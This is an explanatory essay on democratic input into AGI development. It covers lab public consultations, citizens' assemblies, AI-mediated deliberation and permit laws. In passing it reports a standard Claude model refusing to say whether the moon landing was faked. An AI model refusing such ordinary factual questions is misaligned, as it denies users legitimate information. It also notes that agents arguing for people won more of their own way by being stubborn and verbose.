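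Hickok and Rotenberg want the next Senate majority leader to promise public hearings early in 2027 and set a timetable for legislation. The witnesses would include workers, teachers, parents, civil rights advocates, independent scientists and people already harmed by AI systems. The hearings would still only gather public input, but senators would find it harder to ignore the witnesses unnoticed.

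### Votes in other countries

No country appears to have held a national referendum on whether to build AGI. Switzerland has the most suitable procedure for holding one. Citizens there can force a binding national vote on a constitutional amendment by collecting 100,000 signatures within 18 months. But the government and parliament consider the proposal before the vote, so the process usually takes several years, long enough for laboratories to train several generations of models.

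Citizens of the European Union can ask the European Commission to propose a law if they gather a million signatures, with minimum numbers from at least seven countries. The Commission must reply but can refuse. The initiative Reclaim Your Face called for a ban on mass surveillance with facial recognition and similar technology. It fell far short of a million signatures in 2022, even though mass surveillance is a much more familiar issue than AGI.

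## What have the laboratories' own public consultations changed?

No country has asked its citizens whether to build AGI, but several laboratories have asked members of the public what they want from AI. Most of these consultations concerned how a chatbot should behave, such as what it may say about politics or how it should treat disabled people. A company has to settle these questions before it releases a model, and it usually writes the answers down, as Anthropic does in its constitution and OpenAI does in its Model Spec.

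Company staff write these documents. For its 2023 constitution, Anthropic borrowed from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the industry's rules for keeping users safe and principles that other organisations had proposed. Anthropic conceded in its policy memo *Collective Constitutional AI* that a few developers set the values of AI models and that the public had little opportunity to contribute. The memo described an alternative that Anthropic tested in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops methods for collective decisions about technology.

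### From public statements to a trained model

Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in a paper also called *Collective Constitutional AI*, report that a survey company recruited 1,002 American adults for the experiment, roughly matching the population by age, gender, income and region. The organisers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because in trial runs other people had submitted confused or irrelevant statements. But in March 2023 only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so this filter probably excluded a large part of the public that the sample was supposed to represent.

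The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, and anyone who had cast 30 votes could add more. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, but they never discussed the statements with each other. Moderators from the Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates, insults, nonsense and anything that a constitution couldn't put into effect, and kept 275 statements.

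Polis then sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions. For each statement, the researchers estimated how likely a member of each group was to agree, and multiplied the results:

consensus score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B).

If 90% of group A and 80% of group B agree with a statement, its score is 0.72. The researchers worked down the ranking until they had 95 different ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. That put the cut-off at 0.723, so the statement in this example would just have missed it.

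The multiplication gives each group something close to a veto. Suppose group B had only a tenth of the voters, and 60% of them agreed with a statement, along with everyone in group A. The statement would fail with a score of 0.6, even though 96% of all voters supported it. This protects minorities, but it also removes the subjects on which people disagree. One participant wanted AI to put the common good before individual rights, and another wanted it to put individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither statement was included, so the public's constitution didn't settle which should come first.

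Next, three researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For instance, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They needed this form for Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, in which a grader model compares two answers to a prompt and selects the one that better fits a principle. Training then rewards the main model for producing the kind of answer the grader selects.

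Anthropic trained two small models, one on the public's constitution and one on the company's. It used the same data, settings and random seeds for both, so that only the principles differed.

### How the two models compared

About half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and access for people with disabilities, and its principles more often described behaviour to aim for than behaviour to avoid.

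| Measure | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test (MMLU) | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harm rating | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

The two ratings are Elo scores, like those of chess players. Paid raters chatted with two models at once and chose the answer they preferred. The largest gap in the table, 22 points, is small: the higher-rated model would win about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call the gap "only just" statistically significant, while Anthropic's blog post on the experiment reports no significant difference. It is also unclear which model the gap favours, because Huang and colleagues label the measure "Harmfulness" in their table but treat it as harmlessness in their text.

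The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers tested the models with questions that didn't give enough information to answer, such as whether an old or a young stranger has trouble with a phone, and checked whether the models relied on stereotypes. The public's model showed less bias on all nine dimensions in the test, including age, religion and nationality. The difference was especially large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on access. But Anthropic compared only one model of each kind, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary if it trained them again.

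The models also behaved differently in conversation. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. When asked for political opinions, the public's model declined more often, which seems consistent with the public's request for objectivity.

The researchers had no direct way to measure whether either model followed its constitution. They also trained both models on the same prompts, some of which had little to do with the public's principles. Anthropic said this was probably a mistake.

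Anthropic never released the public's model. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) report in *Democratic AI is Possible* that the company did use one of the public's clauses, a principle on respect for disability rights, to train Claude 3, which it released in March 2024. The direct result of 38,252 votes was therefore one principle in a commercial product. This change was small, but it may have made the product better for disabled users.

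### OpenAI's grants and its survey

OpenAI's first step was a grant programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, announced in May 2023. It gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI systems. Nearly 1,000 applicants from 113 countries competed for the grants, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024).

Some of the teams' findings give reasons to be cautious about quick online consultations. Many teams saw opinions change often, even from day to day, so the date of a consultation could affect its result. Participants who joined online were sometimes unusually optimistic about AI, and optimists tended to like how the models behaved. A team from Rappler, a Filipino news site, struggled to transcribe its discussions because speech recognition software worked poorly in Tagalog and other Philippine languages.

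A team called Collective Dialogues had Americans develop guidelines for AI assistants on several subjects, including vaccines. Each guideline had more than 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans alike. But every session included a few people who thought it wrong to stop an AI from answering certain questions, whatever the reason. Majority voting left them with rules they strongly opposed.

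OpenAI said in January 2024 that it would set up a Collective Alignment team to build public input into its models. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale who had advised OpenAI's grant programme, was disappointed with what followed. She writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the programme "never amounted to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support".

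The new team published a larger exercise 19 months later. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries read between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI had picked prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. It then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec and compared the two sets of rankings.

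People agreed with the ranking model about 80% of the time. If this figure counts pairs of answers, random choice would have given 50%. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already been trained on human preference data, so the agreement may come partly from that training rather than from the Model Spec. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

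OpenAI turned some of these disagreements into proposed changes, and its internal reviewers decided which to accept. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary, gives examples of what they decided:

- OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience, whichever politician or cause it concerns.
- It did not allow political content tailored to particular people, although many participants wanted more of it.
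- It postponed allowing erotica for consenting adults, which a large share of participants supported, because it wanted to develop safeguards first.

OpenAI had a good reason to refuse the tailored political content, because a campaign could use the feature to send a different message to every voter. Participants ranked one answer at a time, so they could find a message helpful without having to consider what would happen if millions of people received one. This is an argument against making such a survey binding, but OpenAI could have put it to the participants and asked them again. It didn't check its final proposals with them, so it can't be sure they wanted even the changes it adopted.

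### Discussion at Meta

Meta's Community Forums gave participants a chance to change their minds. In 2022 the company worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, to bring together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries. They met online in small groups to discuss harassment in Meta's virtual reality platform, according to Landemore. Forums in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people, dealt with generative AI, including how open chatbots should be with their users, how they should handle cultural differences and how long companies should keep people's data.

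In Stanford's method, deliberative polling, participants answer a survey, read briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. The organisers can therefore see how opinions change once people know more, which neither an ordinary poll nor Polis shows. In 2023, participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States were mostly willing to accept chatbots that behave like people, provided that users know they are talking to a machine.

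Meta used the forums to inform its policies and products but never promised to follow the results. A company weighs many other considerations when it designs a chatbot, so outsiders can't easily tell which features would have been different without the forums.

### Anthropic's 80,508 interviews

In December 2025, Anthropic ran by far the largest of these consultations. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* reports that an AI interviewer talked to 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages within a week. The interviewer asked what they wanted from AI, whether AI had delivered it and what scared them. Claude classified the answers, and Anthropic published the results in March 2026.

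According to AI Native Landscape's *What 81,000 People Want from AI*, 81% said AI was advancing the life they wanted. People had 2.3 different worries on average, and the most common was that AI is unreliable (26.7%). Open-ended interviews can reveal things a pollster hadn't thought to ask about. One American freelancer, quoted in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, said Claude had helped find the right diagnosis after more than nine years of misdiagnoses.

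However, all the participants were Claude users. People who avoid AI, including those who lost their work to it, were unlikely to be included, so the 81% is better evidence of what Anthropic's customers think than of what the public thinks. When Anthropic later studied American opinion more generally, it found that only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Anthropic continued to make these decisions, though it deserves credit for publishing the figure.

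### The constitution of January 2026

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced Claude's constitution, which was mainly a list of short principles, with one that explains the company's reasoning at length. Landemore notes that Anthropic wrote the new constitution much as it had written the old one, with a small internal team, a handful of outside experts and suggestions from the model. Anthropic didn't ask the public to write or approve it, although the company had shown in 2023 that it could involve the public and had interviewed its users a month before the change.

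After a small team wrote a draft, Anthropic could have let a representative group approve it, reject it or send parts of it back. A small team is useful for drafting because a thousand people who submit separate sentences will not produce a coherent document. In the 2023 experiment, nobody told the model what to do when two of the public's principles conflicted. Many national constitutions also began with a small group. The 1787 convention that drafted the American constitution had 55 delegates, and the document took effect only after elected conventions in the states had ratified it.

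Amodei said in February that he wouldn't yet give representative governments a say in the constitution because "the legislative process is so slow", as quoted in Obsolete. A model's constitution may need changes every few months, but a company can consult people without waiting for a legislature, as Anthropic's week of interviews showed. It could ask a representative sample in a few weeks, much less time than it takes to train a new model.

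Ovadya and colleagues treat the slowness of governments as a reason for companies to develop their own democratic processes. They argue that companies are closer to the relevant information and can act faster, and that the legitimacy of AI shouldn't depend on "the slowest-moving actor". They also point out that AI crosses borders and that some governments are undemocratic. These arguments weaken Amodei's excuse for waiting, but they don't show that a company's process can replace a law, since the company can end its process whenever it likes.

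### How much power did the companies give up?

Ovadya and colleagues developed a scale, the Democracy Levels framework, to measure how much of a decision an authority has handed to a democratic process. They modelled it on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, where control passes gradually from the driver to the machine. They illustrate the levels with rules on how AI may persuade people. The table instead applies them to the decision to start a training run.

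| Level | Who decides | What it could mean for a training run |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The company alone | Executives decide |
| L1 | The company, after hearing the public | Executives ask 1,000 people and then decide |
| L2 | The public, unless the company uses a veto or amendment procedure fixed in advance | A citizens' panel refuses, and executives may overrule it only under that procedure |
| L3 | The public, with binding effect | The panel refuses, and the run doesn't start |
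| L4 | The public, through a binding process that starts automatically | Every run above a certain size goes to a panel |
| L5 | The public also controls when and how such decisions happen | Democratic bodies check one another and set the size that triggers a panel |

They rate Collective Constitutional AI as a move from L0 towards L1. The public informed the training of a research model, but Anthropic decided what to do with the result. If the company had set criteria beforehand for accepting or rejecting the public's principles, the exercise could have reached L2. A binding promise to adopt the principles could have taken it to L3.

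OpenAI's 2025 survey also belongs at L1. Participants ranked sample answers, and OpenAI had to interpret the rankings to produce proposals for the Model Spec. OpenAI's reviewers could then reject a proposal because of safety policy, product plans or practical difficulties. OpenAI also says it is less likely to accept changes from the public to the rules highest in the Model Spec's hierarchy, which override all the others, so the public has the least influence over those rules.

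Ovadya and colleagues warn that a higher level isn't always better, because a company could bind itself to a bad decision if participants were uninformed or unrepresentative, or if someone manipulated the process. They therefore also assess the quality of the process, the company's ability and willingness to carry out the result, and whether the public knows about the process and accepts it. Collective Constitutional AI does well on openness, since its organisers published the data, the code and an unusually frank list of mistakes. It does badly on informing participants and having them discuss the issues. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of public deliberation, cites statements such as "AI should be more convenient" as evidence that the organisers hadn't given participants enough context. By these criteria, Anthropic was right not to make the votes binding, but it should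 have run a better process.

Meta has shown that a technology company can bind itself to a board's decisions. Its Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts on Meta's social networks, but the board's broader opinions on policy are only advisory. Ovadya and colleagues rate the board's power over individual posts as L4, although Meta didn't design the board to represent the public.

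Between 2009 and 2012, Facebook (now Meta) let its users vote on its rules and promised to accept the result if at least 30% of them took part. In the last vote, in December 2012, about 670,000 people voted and 88% of them opposed the company's proposed changes, one of which was to abolish the votes. The result would have been binding only if about 300 million of Facebook's roughly one billion users had voted, so the company went ahead with the changes. A promise to obey the public does little to constrain a company that also sets a condition the public can't realistically meet.

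### Asking how but not whether

The main criticism of all these consultations is that companies ask how a model should behave but never whether to build it. Lovely calls such exercises little more than dressed-up market research, because the companies choose what to do with the answers. The Odyssean Institute makes the same comparison and adds that OpenAI's call for proposals assumed AI would have a permanent place in society. In Lazar and Pascal's terms, the public has input but not control, because the company sets the agenda.

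Collective Constitutional AI asked people to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", which assumes that there will be a chatbot. Moderators removed suggestions that Anthropic couldn't carry out by changing the constitution, including one to keep people with criminal records from using AI. By the same rule, they would have had to remove a statement that Anthropic should stop building more powerful models. Even if they had kept it, the scoring method would probably have discarded it if it divided the two groups of voters, because the method favours statements that both groups support. Such a method is useful for choosing rules for a chatbot's behaviour, but it can't settle a contested yes-or-no question.

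Huang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They warn that their method doesn't give the public a say in a company's "organizational or governance decisions", and that it could do harm if it distracts people from those decisions or if someone presents it as suitable for making them.

Defenders can reply that asking the public how a model should behave is worthwhile in itself. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and a rule about disability or political bias affects them now, whether or not anyone builds AGI. The 2023 experiment produced a less biased model that was about as capable as the standard one, so public involvement need not make a product worse. The laboratories and their partners have also published data and code, tested ways to find agreement between political opponents and learned where online methods fail. A government or an independent assembly could use this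 work for a more serious decision. Ovadya and colleagues think organisations need practice before they hand over more power, since taking on too much at once can backfire.

A laboratory that ran a vote on its own existence would choose the wording, the participants and the information they received, and it would have billions of dollars at stake in the result. A public body would be a better organiser, so OpenAI wasn't necessarily wrong to consult people only about ChatGPT's behaviour.

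This reply justifies narrow consultations as a way to improve products, but not as permission to build AGI. Ovadya and colleagues think the case for handing a decision to a democratic process is strongest when the decision affects outsiders who can't easily opt out and the stakes are high enough to justify the effort. Their examples include the safety standards that an increasingly capable model must meet before release, and whether AI agents may replace human workers. Laboratories have instead consulted the public mostly about decisions that are easier to reverse, such as a chatbot's tone, which a company can change in its next update.

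Laboratories could also use these methods for larger decisions. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model until January, which leaves enough time to pay an independent organiser to ask a representative group whether to go ahead. To get beyond L1, the company would have to say before the group met what it would do if the group said no.

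## Can randomly selected citizens decide about AGI?

A citizens' assembly could consider whether a laboratory should go ahead with building AGI. Organisers choose the members by lottery, a method called sortition, and adjust the draw so that the group resembles the population. The members then hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Governments, schools, museums and other organisations have run more than 1,000 assemblies and similar forums, according to *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026).

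### How an assembly works

Ireland held one of the best-known assemblies in 2016 and 2017, mainly to discuss the country's constitutional ban on abortion. Parliament set the assembly's subjects and committed the government to respond to every recommendation. A polling company recruited 99 citizens who matched the population by sex, age, region and social class, and a Supreme Court judge chaired the meetings. Over five weekends, members heard from doctors, lawyers, ethicists, women whom the ban had affected, and campaigners on both sides. Between talks, they met at small tables to discuss what they had heard, and facilitators made sure everyone got a chance to speak.

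Members then helped to word the ballot papers and voted in secret. In April 2017, 64% of them recommended allowing abortion for any reason. Many politicians thought this went too far for the country, but a parliamentary committee largely agreed with the assembly. The government called a referendum, and 66.4% of voters chose to remove the ban in May 2018.

Assemblies usually have between 50 and 200 members, according to Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*. Suppose an organiser draws 100 people at random from a public that is evenly split on whether to build AGI. The margin of error, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

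1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.098,

or about 10 percentage points. The assembly could split 58 to 42 by luck, so nobody could infer a national majority from that vote. A split of 70 to 30 would be hard to explain by luck. Small minorities may be missing altogether. If a group makes up 1% of the population, the chance that none of its members wins a seat is 0.99^100, or 37%.

Stratification, which means filling quotas for particular groups, removes some of this luck. If 20% of adults are over 65, the organiser of a 100-seat assembly reserves 20 seats for them. But two sexes, four age groups, three levels of education and five regions make 120 combinations, more than there are seats. The organiser can match the total for each characteristic but not every combination, and can't set quotas for an opinion that nobody thought to ask about. The assembly can therefore show which arguments convince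 a wide range of people once they have heard the evidence, but not exactly how the country would vote.

### Two assemblies on AI

The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, and the University of Geneva held an assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how the Federal Statistical Office drew 7,000 addresses at random. Residents received a letter inviting them to complete a survey. Of those invited, 734 completed it and 177 of these volunteered for the assembly, so only about one in 40 people who received the letter was willing and able to give up two weekends.

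The organisers then chose the 40 members by weighted lottery. Volunteers from underrepresented groups had a better chance of being selected, so that the members would roughly match targets for age, sex, education and political views.

| | Survey respondents (734) | Volunteers (177) | Assembly (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| On the political right (8 to 10 on a scale from 0 to 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
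| Canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

The lottery removed the surplus of graduates but only part of the shortage of right-wing members. It also gave the canton of Jura eight seats and Vaud nine, although Vaud has more than ten times as many residents. It could correct only for differences that the survey had measured, and people who ignore a letter about AI may differ from those who answer it in ways that no questionnaire will reveal.

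On the first weekend, members listened to speakers, questioned them and identified eight groups of issues. On the second, they narrowed these to five and wrote their proposals, with the text on a large screen so everyone could check the changes. They made 20 proposals by the organisers' count, including a federal office for AI, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, an independent body to audit AI for ethical compliance, and a label certifying that a human made a work.

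None of the assembly's proposals addressed whether anyone should build AGI. The organisers hadn't asked about this, but members chose their own issues and could have raised it. In the survey beforehand, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The assembly came closest with a general call to limit how far AI systems can make decisions on their own, under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master". An assembly with a broad brief may never consider whether to build AGI unless someone asks it directly.

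The choice of speakers may have influenced the result. The organisers name four: Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center, two members of parliament, and Olga Baranova of CH++, a group that promotes technological expertise in Swiss politics. On average, members left with a more favourable view of AI than they arrived with, and one proposal asked for lasting public funding for AI research at institutions such as EPFL. This may be a good idea, and members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people can't easily notice that an argument is missing if they have never heard it. The recruits in Britain's debate on GM crops grew more worried as they learned more, so learning about a technology doesn't always make people like it. An assembly on AGI could let the laboratories and their critics each choose some of the witnesses, and let members call others.

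Belgium held a larger panel in 2024, while it had the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union. Agence Europe (2024) reported that its 60 members came from 16,000 invitations and met for three weekends between February and April. The Belgian presidency's *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) sets out their nine messages. They wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, and they objected that a few companies, most of them outside Europe, had too much power over its development. They didn't say whether anyone should build AGI. One member wrote a poem that includes the line "The genie is out of the bottle, a world without AI is gone". The panel met too late to influence the EU's AI Act, because negotiators had already agreed on the text.

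Petit and Oleart (2026), who observed the panel, go further in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* and accuse its organisers of "citizenwashing", or creating the illusion that the public has taken part in a decision. They argue that the organisers' framing of the subject steered members towards existing EU policy, which favours investment in new technology and partnerships with business, and made that policy appear to have public support.

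The panel's messages partly support this, since members wanted the EU to invest in European AI. But they also attacked monopolies and suggested a tax on robots, which large technology companies are unlikely to have asked for. Press Club Brussels Europe adds that members' worries about deepfakes and AI's effect on the environment went beyond what EU policy covered. The organisers may have narrowed the discussion, but they didn't fully control its outcome.

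No one appears to have asked a citizens' assembly whether AGI should be built. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for a permanent British assembly on AI, which could take up the question. The proposal came from a one-day event for 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities and elsewhere, who were not chosen by lottery.

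### What governments do with the answers

In 2019, President Emmanuel Macron asked 150 randomly selected people how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. He promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. The group, called the Citizens' Convention for Climate, delivered 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron immediately rejected three, including a 4% tax on dividends, and accepted the rest. That December, he complained that a text wasn't the Bible or the Koran just because 150 citizens had written it.

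Estimates of how many proposals France adopted differ widely. In March 2021, the environmental news site Reporterre found that the government had adopted 10% of the proposals unchanged, weakened 37% and rejected 53%. Some advocates of assemblies put the share adopted above 60%. A figure that high must count weakened proposals as adopted, and probably includes some that the government carried out later. One of the weakened proposals was a ban on domestic flights. The convention wanted it to apply wherever a train took less than four hours, but the climate law of August 2021 applied it only where the train took less than two and a half.

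France therefore adopted about a tenth of the proposals as written and roughly half in some form. That is far from "without filter", and the members gave the government's response 3.3 out of 10. Still, Democracy Without Borders' *Why Davos attendees should be backing a Global Citizens' Assembly* credits the convention with influencing the most ambitious climate bill France had seen.

Ireland's record is also less consistent than the abortion vote suggests. An earlier convention of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair led to the 2015 referendum that legalised same-sex marriage. It also recommended lowering the voting age to 16, but no government has called a referendum on that. Politicians seem to follow an assembly mostly when it helps them do something they were already considering. A government that depended on investment in AI could easily set aside an assembly's refusal of AGI. Belgium's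 German-speaking community partly addresses this problem by requiring its parliament to explain publicly why it rejects a recommendation.

Making an assembly's decisions binding would solve the problem of low uptake, but voters can't remove the assembly's members. The philosopher Cristina Lafont, whom Petit and Oleart quote, objects that an assembly requires everyone else to defer blindly to a few people. She writes that "empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many". Most citizens haven't heard the evidence that changed the members' minds, and may not know the assembly took place. Members of the Belgian panel were surprised by how little interest their country's media took in them.

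Lafont's objection is strong against an assembly that could permit or forbid AGI on its own, but weaker against the Irish model, in which the whole electorate made the final decision. Irish voters don't simply defer to assemblies. In March 2024, they rejected by large majorities two amendments on family and care that had grown out of a later assembly's recommendations, although the government had changed the wording. An assembly on AGI could examine the evidence and draft a question, then leave the decision to a referendum or to parliament. Because members aren't elected, they need no campaign donations and can't seek another term, so the super PACs that spent heavily on the 2026 midterms would have less to offer them.

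### Which decisions suit an assembly?

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept for the sake of those values. They shouldn't diagnose technical incidents, because that takes speed and specialised knowledge, and sharing the details with a large group could be dangerous. In an emergency, officials have to act before an assembly could meet. Xiyue therefore suggests that assemblies should help set limits on officials' emergency powers in advance and later review whether institutions acted legitimately.

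If Australia had held such an assembly before the Medicare breach, its members could have decided how soon a company must report an intrusion and when officials may order the company to switch off a model. Engineers would still have had to work out what the agent had done. After the breach, an assembly could have judged whether a delay of 84 days was acceptable.

Whether to build AGI is largely a question about values and acceptable risk, so by Xiyue's reasoning an assembly could help answer it. Experts would have to give members some idea of how likely a catastrophe is and how much experts disagree about it. The two roles are not completely separate, because experts who decide which tests count as evidence of danger will also influence how much risk people think they are accepting.

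Ordinary people can probably learn enough to decide about AGI. Enríquez and colleagues cite studies in which participants in deliberative forums learned facts about policy and changed their views in response to evidence. The residents on Cambridge's review board also mastered recombinant DNA, but they had four months. The Swiss assembly had only four days to cover all of AI.

Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, would give members much longer. He proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve two years, after a three-month briefing on AI. They would select three constitutions for AI models. Laboratories and research organisations could submit candidate constitutions, as could members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures. A laboratory that wanted federal contracts would have to train its model on one of the three. The Center for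 AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, would analyse the candidate constitutions and could reconvene the council if AI developed beyond what the chosen constitutions could handle.

The council would have more power than the Swiss or Belgian assemblies, because federal contracts would depend on its choices. Frazier expects few laboratories to give up those contracts, and he thinks private customers might come to prefer approved models too. But a laboratory could forgo the contracts and keep building whatever it liked. Experts from government and industry would compile the council's training materials, so the companies would help teach the people who judged their constitutions. The council would decide how models behave, but not whether anyone should build much more capable ones.

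Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas wrote *We need to democratize AI* in response to events at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman and he returned within days. They think the board gave way so easily partly because it lacked legitimacy. Four people had made the decision and explained it only in the vaguest terms. According to Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and Tasioulas would replace the appointed directors with a citizens' assembly drawn from all over the world, or add such an assembly to the board.

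With a board's powers, such an assembly could see unreleased models and incident reports, and could block a training run before it began. But Altman came back largely because nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Employees could threaten an assembly in the same way. An assembly's greater legitimacy might win it more outside support, but staff and investors could still take the work elsewhere unless the same rule applied to every company. A laboratory is also unlikely to give an assembly these powers voluntarily. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* argues that plans for public deliberation at OpenAI avoided the questions closest to its profits, such as who decides on the release of new versions.

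### Can AI help people deliberate?

Assemblies are slow and expensive, so researchers are testing whether AI can help more people take part. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the best-known experiment, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They trained a language model to mediate between people in small groups and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a group wrote down an opinion on a political question. The model drafted several statements for the group, predicted how each member would rank them, and selected one the group was likely to accept. The members criticised the statement, and the model revised it.

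Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and found them clearer and less biased. Groups also ended less divided than they started. More than 5,700 people took part, and the results held up in a virtual citizens' assembly representative of the British population. But the human mediators were other participants, not professionals, and the members wrote to the mediator instead of talking to each other. The method also looks for common ground, so if a group was split over whether to build AGI, the model might produce a statement that everyone could accept because it left that question out.

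AI mediators may be biased. Landemore cites an Economist investigation that found that 25 leading models often expressed more extreme values than the average respondent in 88 countries. An organiser who used an AI mediator to summarise an assembly's views would have to let the members correct the summary.

With the Habermas Machine, people still had to write their own opinions and criticisms. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested a system that needs less from them. An AI agent interviews a person and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. In most of the experiments, the agents had to divide a budget among four priorities in AI safety, while a separate agent drafted the result. The researchers measured how close the group's budget came to what each person wanted:

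similarity = 100 − ½ × Σ|pᵢ − gᵢ|,

where pᵢ is the percentage that the person would spend on priority i and gᵢ is the percentage that the group settles on. If somebody wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group gives each priority 25, the similarity is 100 − ½ × (15 + 5 + 5 + 15) = 80.

The researchers first had AI agents hold almost 6,000 discussions on behalf of invented people. Agents got more of what their person wanted if they were told to write longer messages or be less cooperative. They also did better if they spoke later or ran on Claude rather than one of four rival models. A real system would therefore have to keep people from gaining influence by telling their agents to be stubborn and talk a lot.

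Next, 746 Americans each tried three methods. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an agent represented them, and 6.1 when a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. Anthis and colleagues say that agents closed 68% of the gap between the single system and taking part in person. That figure seems to come from a longer questionnaire, since on these ratings they closed only a little over half of it. When participants joined the discussion themselves, the other four members were AI agents, so the experiment doesn't show how agents compare with an assembly of people.

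Anthis and colleagues recommend using such agents to amplify what people say, not to replace them. Chwalisz and colleagues are more doubtful, because they think one of the main benefits of an assembly is that members practise listening, reasoning and living with disagreement, which they don't do if software argues for them.

### Why simulated citizens can't consent

Before an assembly meets, an organiser could use simulated citizens to find confusing questions or anticipate what members will want to know. But simulated citizens may be too agreeable to show where people will disagree. When Anthis and colleagues asked agents representing invented people to write rules for swarms of AI agents, the discussions ended at the earliest possible point because everyone already agreed.

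Even a perfect simulation couldn't give consent on anyone's behalf. An estate agent who can predict with 99% accuracy which homeowners would accept an offer still can't sell their houses without asking them, because a prediction that someone would agree is not an agreement. An invented citizen has even less standing, because there is no real person who could be asked, lose something if AGI goes wrong, or later withdraw permission.

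An AI agent that a real person has authorised is a different case. People let lawyers act for them, and they could knowingly let an agent vote on AGI if they could see what it had agreed to and overrule it. But the agent may not be able to predict from a brief interview how that person would answer a question they have never thought about. People may also change their minds when they take part. In the experiment, participants shifted their own budgets by 15.4 percentage points on average after joining a discussion, compared with 13.9 when an agent took their place. The agent would probably also run on a model made by one of the laboratories asking for permission.

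## How could permission be required before a laboratory proceeds?

A citizens' assembly can recommend that a laboratory wait, but the laboratory can still start training unless a law stops it. Prior authorisation forbids an activity until a public body permits it. The developer has to make its case before acting, and it may not proceed if the public body doesn't respond.

American drug law shows how much that default matters. From 1938, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In September 1960, a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the FDA, found the safety evidence weak. Because the company could sell the drug if the FDA did nothing, she kept telling it that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time.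 Late in 1961, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962, Congress reversed the default, and companies have since needed FDA approval before selling a new drug.

American laboratories have more freedom than drug companies had in 1938, because they don't have to apply to anyone.

### What a permit law must settle

Any such law has six parts:

- Trigger: what a developer may not do without permission, such as start a training run, use a model internally or release it.
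- Authorising body: who says yes or no.
- Evidence: what the developer must show, and how convincingly.
- Default: what happens if the authorising body misses its deadline or can't agree.
- Revocation: who can withdraw permission, for what reasons and how quickly.
- Sanction: what happens to a developer that goes ahead anyway.

One weak part can spoil the others. A demanding safety test achieves little if it applies only at release, after months of internal use.

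### Five proposals compared

The Statement on Superintelligence, a one-sentence open letter from October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser, according to Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*.

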